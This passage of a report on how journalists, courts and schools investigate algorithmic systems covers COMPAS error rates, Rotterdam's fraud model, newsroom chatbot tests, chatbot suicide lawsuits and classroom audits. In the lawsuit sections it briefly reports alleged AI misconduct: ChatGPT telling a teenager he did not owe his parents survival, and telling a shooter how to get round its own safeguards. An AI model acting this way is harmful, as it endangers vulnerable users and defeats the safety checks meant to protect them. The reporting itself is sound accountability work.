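- FPR is the false positive rate.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate.

The equation follows from counting people. For example, a tool might have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 for two groups of 1,000 people, one with a base rate of 0.5 and the other with 0.4.

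| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Of these, rated higher risk (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| People wrongly rated higher risk, if the correct ratings are 60% of the total | 217 | 173 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| **False positive rate** | 43% | 29% |

The tool is equally reliable for both groups in Northpointe's sense, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who will not reoffend is much more likely to be wrongly flagged if she belongs to the first group. That group has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more of its members and makes more mistakes, and those mistakes fall on a smaller number of people who will not reoffend.

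A designer could try to raise the second group's false positive rate to 43 per cent. To keep the PPV at 0.6, the tool would then have to miss only 2.5 per cent of that group's reoffenders, while still missing 35 per cent in the first group. The inequality would move from false positives to missed reoffenders. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so any tool with equal predictive values would have had at least one error rate that differed between the groups.

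Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a closely related result about each group's average scores. The only exceptions are perfect prediction and equal base rates. The result holds for any scoring method, so a human judge estimating each defendant's risk would face the same conflict.

Better engineering can reduce the total number of errors, but somebody still has to decide which inequality to accept. A judge wants to know how reliable a score is, while a defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Chouldechova shows that when higher scores bring stricter penalties, unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment. The base rates are also open to question, because ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily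 for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent is due to policing rather than reoffending.

### What followed, and an error in the data

ProPublica published its data, so outsiders could find a mistake in it three years later. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) spotted the mistake from the dates on which people had received their scores. The reporters had correctly dropped people they had observed for less than two years, but had mistakenly kept those who had already been rearrested. That left 998 too many reoffenders in the file. Correcting the mistake lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent and also changes the predictive values. It leaves the false positive rate unchanged and barely affects the false negative rate, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

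By then the file had become perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. The investigation had less obvious effects on the courts. Two months after publication, for instance, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could keep using COMPAS, with warnings.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks ProPublica's story also narrowed the debate. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether COMPAS would have been just if its errors had fallen equally on both races, since judges would still have been detaining people for crimes they had not committed, based on a score that defendants could hardly challenge. ProPublica also reported that the score was right only 61 per cent of the time, and that only 20 per cent of the people it predicted would commit violent crimes did so, but the racial gap drew most of the attention.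 Narayanan sees the same pattern in hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether the products can predict job performance.

### Rebuilding Rotterdam's fraud model

ProPublica had the scores and outcomes but not the formula. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the formula, but not the outcomes, for a model that the city of Rotterdam built with the consultancy Accenture. From 2017, the city used the model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules and investigated around 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. In some investigations, officials visited homes and reportedly sorted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

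Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues recount in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over both the code and the trained model, although Amsterdam later opened a welfare model to the same newsroom. Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts summarising it. The reporters found the individual records, without names, in the code of the web page that displayed the charts, and the city confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident. After taking legal advice, the reporters decided to use the records and delete them after publication. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, points out that most municipalities are far less forthcoming.

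The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. It ran them through 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions such as whether the person is a woman. Each tree corrected some of the earlier trees' errors, and the model combined their results into a score between 0 and 1.

To isolate the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the records, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, left everything else the same, and ran both through the model. They found that women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged by the model. In a similar test on a set of language variables, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch to be flagged.

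A profile the reporters called a "migrant mother" was more than five times as likely to be flagged as one of a single Dutch man. This is weak evidence about typical claimants, because the team built its profiles largely from characteristics it already knew would raise the score. Building profiles by changing records can also create unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a small child, though tests on artificial data mostly gave similar results.

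The larger gap is that the records did not show who had broken the rules, so Braun and colleagues could compare how often the model flagged each group but could not calculate a false positive rate or a predictive value. They acknowledge that some groups may break the rules more often than others, and that recorded fraud depends on whom the city has chosen to investigate.

Two of their findings do not depend on any definition of fairness. The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50 per cent better at predicting fraud than choosing people at random. The model also scored young people harshly on the basis of very little data. Age affected the score more than anything else, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have had about 880.

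van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, write that Rotterdam discontinued the model in 2023 after the investigation. But the city had already stopped using it in 2021. The Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes that decision to outside auditors, who had warned of biased results and found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them. The journalists' contribution was to let the public see how the model worked. Rotterdam accepted their overall findings and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, but it declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

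### Putting the same questions to many chatbots

Reporters can test a public system without anyone's cooperation, although some companies' terms of service forbid it. If the system gives scores, they can change one detail of the input and see whether the score changes. Narayanan cites a 2021 test in which the journalists Harlan and Schnuck did this with Retorio, a tool that assesses job applicants on video. The same video scored much higher when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face.

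Chatbots take more work to investigate, because testers have to decide what counts as a bad answer. In three recent tests, two by news organisations and one by academic researchers, they decided this in very different ways.

| Test | Answers | What counted as a failure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC, 2025 | 2,709 | Anything that could materially mislead the user, including poor sourcing | 45% had a significant issue |
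| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | 180 | Not rejecting a false claim clearly throughout | About a quarter failed |
| Academic audit, 2026 | 12,600 | Choosing a wrong option out of five | Four of six chatbots were right more than 90% of the time |

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and judged the answers. A third of the answers had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major accuracy errors. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, according to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*. The broadcasters tested the free versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, so paying users may have had better results.

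The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how six AI chatbots handle foreign propaganda. They chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral and the other was worded as if the story were true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled. NewsGuard's staff typed all 30 questions into each chatbot in mid-July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* explains that an answer passed only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

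NPR judged chatbot answers by a strict rule. When asked about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. The chatbot didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR counted the answer as a failure, which seems right, since many readers would have stopped before the warning.

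NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines. The search engines left a falsehood completely unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries above search results. The comparison makes NPR's figures much more useful to readers, who have to choose where to look for information.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six chatbots over 14 days in February on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reports in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6 per cent and GPT-5 scored 85.0 per cent. In a smaller comparison, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. All six did worst in Hindi, where they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. More than 70 per cent of the errors came from failing to find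 the right source.

When the researchers added a subtle false detail to the questions, chatbots that had scored 88 to 96 per cent dropped to between 19 and 70 per cent. The chatbots NPR tested handled false premises much better, possibly because fact-checkers had already examined the stories in that test. A chatbot can find a published correction of a propaganda story, but no such correction exists for a detail that a researcher has just altered or a user has misremembered.

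An answer with the right fact but a misleading source could fail the broadcasters' test and pass the academic one, so the table does not show that the share of bad answers from chatbots fell from 45 per cent to under 10 per cent in a few months.

### Collecting what users saw

A reporter who questions an AI system may not see what it shows other people. Columbia Journalism Review reported in April 2026 that what a chatbot remembers about a user can shape the information it gives them. To study this, reporters can collect records from users who agree to share them, remove identifying details, and compare what the system showed different people.

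In late 2020, The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that covers technology, began paying a panel of more than 1,000 Americans to use software that recorded what Facebook showed them. Facebook's chief executive had told Congress that the site had stopped recommending political groups. In January 2021, The Markup reported that the panel's records showed Facebook was still recommending them. Later that month, the company said it would keep such groups out of its recommendations for the long term, though the attack on the US Capitol had also put it under pressure.

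Reporters could do the same with chatbots, since ChatGPT, for example, lets users download their past conversations. But people tell chatbots about their health, their money and their relatives, so those who agree to share their whole history may be unusual. More claimants might agree if the benefits adviser asked them for only one conversation each.

### Weaknesses of newsroom tests

Small tests are unreliable for ranking products. If a chatbot rejects three-quarters of false claims, a test with 30 separate questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 percentage points. NPR's margin was probably wider, because its questions came in pairs, each pair about one story. A chatbot that passed 25 of 30 questions would not be clearly better than one that passed 21.

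Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and unlike normal use. The objection is a fair reason not to treat the result as a general error rate, but leading questions are a good way to test whether a chatbot will correct its user. NPR asked equal numbers of neutral and leading questions, so a reporter using the same design can report the two results separately.

Published results also go out of date quickly. Google said it had already updated some of the answers, and the queries NPR reported to Microsoft no longer produced an AI summary. Repeating the same 30 questions would prove little, so reporters can keep some questions unpublished for a second round. The EBU is looking for ways to repeat its study regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

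Newsrooms have their own interests. In June 2025, four months before the joint study appeared, the BBC threatened one of the four companies in it, Perplexity, with legal action over the use of its journalism. The trade publication Press Gazette covered the results under the headline *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025). Other publishers have signed deals with AI companies, which could make them too lenient. These interests don't make a finding false, but they are a good reason to publish every question and answer and to hide the chatbot's name from the people who mark its replies.

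Editors also prefer stories about striking failures to stories about systems that work. Suppose a reporter tests 20 fair systems for bias, using a method that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. She has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If she writes only about a system that the test wrongly flagged, her readers cannot tell that she tested 19 others unless she reports it.

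## What can courts find out about an AI system?

Someone who sues a company can ask a judge to make it hand over documents that reporters can often get only through a leak. In an American civil case, this happens during discovery, when each side can obtain documents and data relevant to the dispute and question witnesses under oath. Lawyers can also demand records from people and businesses outside the case.

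A company can object that a request for information is irrelevant or would cost too much, and the judge decides whether to order it to comply. Unlike a user or a newspaper, the judge can punish a company that ignores the order by fining it, telling the jury to treat a disputed fact as proved, or letting the other side win outright.

If the cleaner sued over the benefits chatbot, her lawyer could question the official who approved the launch and ask for the contractor's instructions, the agency's test results and the chatbot's logs for other claimants who gave weekly earnings. That would probably reveal what caused the error and how many people it affected, neither of which the benefits adviser could establish from outside.

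### What a complaint can establish

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (the person suing) describes what happened and names the laws the defendant allegedly broke. In chatbot cases, the plaintiff often has important evidence before discovery starts, because the conversations are saved in the user's account.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued its maker, OpenAI, on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parents quote the chatbot telling him that he did not owe them survival. They also allege that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, and that the company could have blocked such conversations,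 as it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The quotations and OpenAI's count could both be accurate, since they come from months of conversation. Jurors would need to know what the chatbot said after each warning and whether he could easily get around the warnings, and they couldn't learn that from the quotations or the count.

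Word counts have the same weakness. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son, Mathias, also died by suicide. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports Habib's statement that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, alleges that the chatbot led him into philosophical conversations unprompted. The full log should show who raised the subject. The log alone cannot show why he died, so a court would also hear from people who knew him and from medical experts.

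### What a judge decides before seeing the evidence

Early in a case, the defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it. The judge then assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. News reports can easily make this ruling sound like a finding about the product.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for role-playing with chatbots, and its partner Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to one of the app's characters. The defendants argued that software is a service and that the law on defective products did not apply.

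In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) explains that the judge treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from its ideas or expressions. She also held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because the companies had allegedly known of a risk they could control. The companies had argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but the judge was not prepared to accept that so early in the case.

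The ruling lets later plaintiffs reach discovery. But the judge did not find that Character.AI was defective or that it caused Setzer's death, and no court will now decide either question in this case. *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that Character.AI and Google settled without admitting liability or disclosing the terms.

### Twenty million conversations

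A court can order an AI company to give its opponents in a lawsuit records of users' conversations. In a copyright case, *The New York Times* and other news publishers accuse OpenAI of copying their articles to train its models, and they wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work for users. OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million conversations from a two-year period, but later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant ones. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, after removing details that identified users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

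OpenAI objected that 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 that did. The others are still useful, because an expert who saw only the 2,000 could not calculate how often ChatGPT reproduces an article, and would have to trust that OpenAI had found every relevant conversation.

A sample of this size would also be very useful for finding rare faults. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations should appear in it about 200 times, whereas the thousands of people who tested chatbots at DEF CON would probably have missed it. But the publishers' lawyers and experts received the conversations under a confidentiality order, for use in the copyright case, so they cannot search the conversations for bad benefits advice and publish what they find.

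Discovery also affects people who are not involved in the lawsuit. For several months in 2025, Judge Wang required OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, in case they contained evidence. Those users had no practical say in the decision.

### Experts and cross-examination

Most plaintiffs need an expert to understand what a company hands over. In 2016, Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in New York, ordered the city's medical examiner to give a defendant the source code of its Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that estimated how likely it was that a mixture of DNA included a particular person's. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes discarded data in a way its users might not have known about. He could not have discovered this from the program's results in his client's case.

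The tool was a conventional program. A neural network's source code would be less informative, because the network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights. An expert in a chatbot case would want to run the same version of the model that the user had talked to, with the same instructions, and to read the developer's test results. That version may no longer be available to the public. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the suicide cases, so an outsider cannot repeat the conversation in ChatGPT.

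Opposing lawyers can question an expert witness under oath before trial and again in front of the jury. Cross-examination can bring out who is paying her, what data she left out and whether she would reach the same conclusion if one of her assumptions were wrong. It can also show that a company's engineer warned a manager about a fault before the launch. Lawyers cannot cross-examine a model in this way, because its explanation of an answer would be just another output.

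### Three challenges to scoring systems

People challenged algorithmic scores in court before they sued over chatbots. Three well-known cases concerned criminal sentencing in Wisconsin, teachers' jobs in Houston and welfare fraud in the Netherlands.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the software that ProPublica investigated, which rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge them because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept the calculation secret.

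In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's appeal over the use of risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial software tool, in his sentencing. It reasoned that he could check the questions and answers behind the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long. It also required sentencing reports to warn judges that the method was secret and that nobody had validated it on people in Wisconsin. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers, yet the court had turned down a request from Northpointe, the tool's developer, to submit a brief.

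Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that compared their students' progress on tests with progress across the state. A low score could contribute to a teacher's dismissal. SAS would not reveal its calculations to the teachers or the district, and the district did not check the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. Each score also depended on other teachers' results, so correcting one could change many others.

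The judge ruled that the claim that the district had denied teachers a fair procedure could go to trial, but he did not find that any particular score was wrong. The district settled instead, and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

The Dutch system, SyRI, combined government records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing to pick out people for fraud investigations. Officials used it in poorer neighbourhoods. A group of civil rights organisations, a trade union and two writers challenged the law behind it. The government refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could change their behaviour to avoid detection. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked.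 The government did not appeal.

| Case | What people could see | What stayed secret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis*, 2016 | The defendant's answers and scores | How COMPAS weighted the answers | Judges could keep using it, with warnings and limits |
| *Houston*, 2017 | Teachers' scores and a general description of the method | The software and detailed calculations | The teachers' claim could go to trial; the district settled |
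| SyRI, 2020 | The law and the types of data it allowed | The risk model, and which people it had flagged | The court struck down the law |

None of the courts in these cases learned exactly how the software produced a score. Instead, they decided who should bear the consequences of not knowing. The Wisconsin court placed them on the defendant, while the courts in Houston and The Hague placed them on the public body that wanted to use the system. The second approach seems fairer, because a public body can refuse to buy software it is not allowed to explain, and a defendant has no choice. But Loomis had a weaker case than the teachers, since his judge said the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

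These rulings make it much easier for a layperson to bring a challenge. The teachers had to show only that they could not find out whether SAS had made a mistake, without having to prove that it had. A judge can understand this without knowing statistics.

### The Los Angeles verdict

No jury has yet decided whether a company's design harmed a user in the chatbot cases described here. The closest evidence comes from a social media case in Los Angeles, where a jury in March 2026 awarded $6 million to a young woman, known in court as Kaley, for harm to her mental health from using Instagram and YouTube as a child.

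*Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) describes how her lawyers based the case on features the companies had designed, such as beauty filters and a feed that never ends, rather than on what other people had posted. The jury found that YouTube and Meta, which owns Instagram, had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. Both companies said they would appeal.

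McWaters and Stubblefield describe a narrower finding than Dupré, who writes that the jurors found the platforms to be "defective products". A California judge had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products under product liability law, but let negligence claims continue. The jury therefore had to judge how the companies had behaved. Garcia's claims against Character.AI went further because the Florida judge was willing to treat that app as a product.

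The verdict shows that jurors will hold a company responsible for the design of its software, but it is weaker evidence that they can evaluate an algorithm. A juror who has used Instagram knows what an endless feed is like, and can judge whether a company took reasonable care without learning how the software ranks videos. An engineer also can't learn from the finding of negligence how much each feature contributed to the harm, or what would have happened if Meta had removed one.

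Much of the dispute in such cases is about people's lives. Before the next round of California trials, lawyers argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. The companies have an interest in pointing to other causes of the teenagers' distress. Jurors have to weigh those causes against the platforms' design, and a machine learning expert would have no particular advantage at this.

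### Can jurors judge technical evidence?

In *The American Jury* (1966), the classic study of whether juries decide sensibly, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided. Judge and jury agreed about 78 per cent of the time. They disagreed no more often in the cases that the judges considered difficult to understand. Disagreement should have been more common there if jurors had been unable to follow the evidence, as sceptics expect them to be in technical cases.

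Agreement does not prove that either of them was right, and few of those trials probably resembled a dispute about a language model. In 2009, the psychologists McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez ran a more specific test. They asked 248 people eligible for jury service to read about a case in which an expert described his own experiment, which was sound in some versions and seriously flawed in others. Participants rated the evidence lower when the experiment lacked a control group, but not when it had a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result) or when the experimenter could have influenced the outcome.

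These readers had no second expert to point out the flaw, and providing one is a large part of what a trial adds. Jurors probably do reasonably well when both sides can afford good experts and a judge excludes unreliable methods. They are more likely to go wrong when only one side has an expert. If a jury had to decide whether COMPAS was fair, for instance, ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's would each sound convincing alone. Jurors who heard both could understand that the dispute was about which kind of fairness should count, even if they could not follow Chouldechova's proof.

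Judges are the realistic alternative to jurors, and they usually aren't engineers either. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had to decide *Loomis* without understanding COMPAS. Engineers would understand more of the evidence, but many work for the industry on trial, and they have no special skill in deciding what precautions a company owes a child.

### Proposed Rule 707

Courts also encounter AI as a source of evidence. A prosecutor might offer a match from facial recognition software, or a patient might offer a program's conclusion that her doctor missed a diagnosis. When a human expert gives this kind of opinion in federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies. To admit the opinion, the judge must find it more likely than not that it will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case.

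A party could avoid this check by presenting an AI system's output without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, says it is unclear whether Rule 702 covers such evidence. The proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to it.

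The committee published a first version of the rule for comment in August 2025, after an 8–1 vote in which the Department of Justice dissented, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commentators thought the rule was premature because courts had not yet faced the problem. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Critics also feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

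In May 2026, the committee revised the draft. Anyone who offers AI evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and would have to give the other side notice. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee's draft notes suggest that the judge ask, among other things:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
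- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it;
- whether the opposing side has enough information about how and why it works.

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the notes advise judges to exclude the evidence in most cases. Judges could still admit it if an expert described how the developers trained the system and showed that its error rate is low. This is a sensible compromise, since a well-tested system may be reliable even if its workings are obscure. But it relies heavily on validation studies, which developers often carry out themselves.

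The rule is not in force. The committee decided in May to consult technical experts before going further, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. By November 2026 officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

Even if the rule passed, it would not help somebody in Loomis's position. It would bind only federal courts, and the federal rules of evidence mostly do not apply to sentencing.

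### Where the chatbot cases stand

In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raine family's. One purpose was to handle shared discovery, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Each family keeps its own claim, but OpenAI does not have to fight over the same internal documents in several courts, and lawyers can divide the work of reading them. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the litigation could last for years. In August, Ethan Schulman, the judge now in charge, approved a team of lawyers to lead the litigation.

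On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, particularly to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and raise concerns about AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

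A state can usually sue over misleading claims without proving that the product killed or injured a particular person, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. The state's case depends more on what OpenAI's staff knew when the company described ChatGPT as safe, and discovery can produce evidence of that, such as their emails and test results.

| Case | Stage in early December 2026 | What a court has decided |
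|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Settled | Most claims could proceed; no finding on the cause of death |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and the other coordinated California cases | Before trial | One judge should manage the cases together; no finding that ChatGPT caused harm |
| The eight states' suits | Filed in October | No reported finding on the allegations |
| News publishers' copyright case | Undecided | OpenAI had to produce 20 million conversations |

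### What lawsuits leave out

A settlement can pay a family years before a trial would, and spare them from hearing strangers discuss their child's last messages. But it usually ends the search for evidence. The public may never see the documents that led a company to pay, and it can be hard to tell even how many cases have been settled. In articles published a day or so apart in March 2026, Futrelle reported that Character.AI had settled two suits, while Dupré reported only one.

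A case that continues may not reveal much more, because judges routinely issue protective orders that restrict who can see confidential material. These orders protect the privacy of chatbot users, and a company will hand over its records more readily if its competitors can't read them. But they may also prevent an expert who finds a dangerous fault from warning other people who use the system. A protective order covered the source code of New York's DNA program until 2017, when ProPublica persuaded Judge Caproni to lift the order and then published the code.

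OpenAI lost a similar argument in December 2026, when a judge in California ordered a school shooter's conversations with ChatGPT to be made public (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The shooting, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had killed eight victims and injured 27 people that February. Victims, their families and the provincial government sued OpenAI, which wanted to keep the conversations confidential. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that the judge removed most of the redactions. Outsiders should now be able to check a September report in *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT told the shooter how to get round its own safeguards.

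Courts also mostly act after somebody has suffered harm. In December 2026, 19 months after Adam Raine's death, his family's case was still awaiting trial. The SyRI ruling is a partial exception, since the claimants challenged the law itself and did not have to prove that the system had wrongly flagged them. Lawsuits also don't show how common a harm is. Lawyers choose cases with serious injuries and good records, so 50 suits against a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people could represent all the cases of harm or a small fraction of them.

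Cost rules out many other cases. *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey moves forensic testimony answers to the top* (Robinson, 2026) reports that 42.6 per cent of 47 responses gave a price above $550 an hour for a forensic expert's testimony. The survey is small, but at $550 an hour, 100 hours of the expert's work alone would cost $55,000, which is more than the cleaner would receive in 15 years if her housing benefit were worth $300 a month. Lawyers who are paid only if they win are more willing to take a case about a death than one about a few months' rent, so she would probably need a legal charity or other claimants willing to sue with her. To find those claimants, she would need the agency's logs, which she could normally obtain only after suing.

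## What can schools contribute?

Schools can prepare people to scrutinise AI systems, which most pupils will later deal with as job applicants, claimants or jurors. Almost everybody goes to school, whereas few people can afford a lawsuit to find out how an AI system treated them. Schools can also examine the AI systems that their pupils use, or that help teachers make decisions about pupils.

A lesson can succeed even if pupils find no problems, as long as they learn how to look for them. An examination of the school's own software must meet a higher standard, because its findings must be sound and reach someone who can act on them. Schools have some advantages in doing this, since hundreds of pupils may use the same program for the same tasks and can compare results. As a customer, the school can also ask the supplier for test results before renewing the contract.

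### A classroom audit, step by step

*Learning About Algorithm Auditing in Five Steps*, by Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, adapts professional auditors' procedure for teenagers. Pupils form a hypothesis, choose inputs, run the tests, analyse the results and report them.

The researchers developed these steps over three rounds of workshops at a science centre in the north-eastern United States. In the first round, teenagers looked for moments when TikTok filters went wrong, and some drew conclusions from haphazard tests. By the third round, the researchers asked for at least 30 test pictures, up from about five, and had participants plan them on a grid with a different variable along each axis. The five steps took seven and a half hours.

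A hypothetical school uses AI software that suggests a mark out of 20 for each essay, and the teacher can change the mark.

A pupil who recently moved to the country suspects that the software marks her down when she mentions it. The class turns her suspicion into a hypothesis that a test could contradict, which is that an essay gets a lower mark if its writer mentions having recently started to learn English.

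The pupils write 30 short essays under invented names. They then copy each essay and change only one sentence, from "I have spoken English all my life" to "I started learning English two years ago". If they also added spelling mistakes, they could not tell which change had affected the mark.

They submit each original essay twice and each copy once, and write down all 90 marks. They need the repeat because AI software can give the same essay two different marks.

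**Compare.** The class counts how often the mark differed from the one the original first received.

| What the class submitted | Lower mark | Same mark | Higher mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original again | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| The copy with the changed sentence | 14 | 12 | 4 |

The software is slightly inconsistent, but resubmitting an unchanged essay raised the mark as often as it lowered it. Changing the sentence altered 18 marks, lowering 14 and raising four. Pupils can judge how surprising this is by tossing coins, since 18 tosses produce 14 or more heads only about 1.5 per cent of the time. The result is good evidence for the hypothesis, but it does not show why the marks fell or how often teachers correct them.

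The class sends its findings to the head teacher and whoever bought the software. It includes the essays and every mark so that somebody else can repeat the test.

Yu (2024), a student researcher on the project, observed that in practice the audit steps overlapped and fed into one another, and suggested adding reflection as a sixth step.

### What teenagers have found

*Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-week workshop in which 13 teenagers aged 14 and 15 built projects that used machine learning, such as programs that recognise movements, and tested one another's. They found biases that the builders had not expected, and worked out which gaps in the training data might have caused them. The researchers gave them auditing tasks in interviews before and after the workshop, and their later answers showed a more nuanced understanding of how data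 can lead to harmful bias. Building a model probably helped, because students who have chosen training examples themselves know where to look for the gaps.

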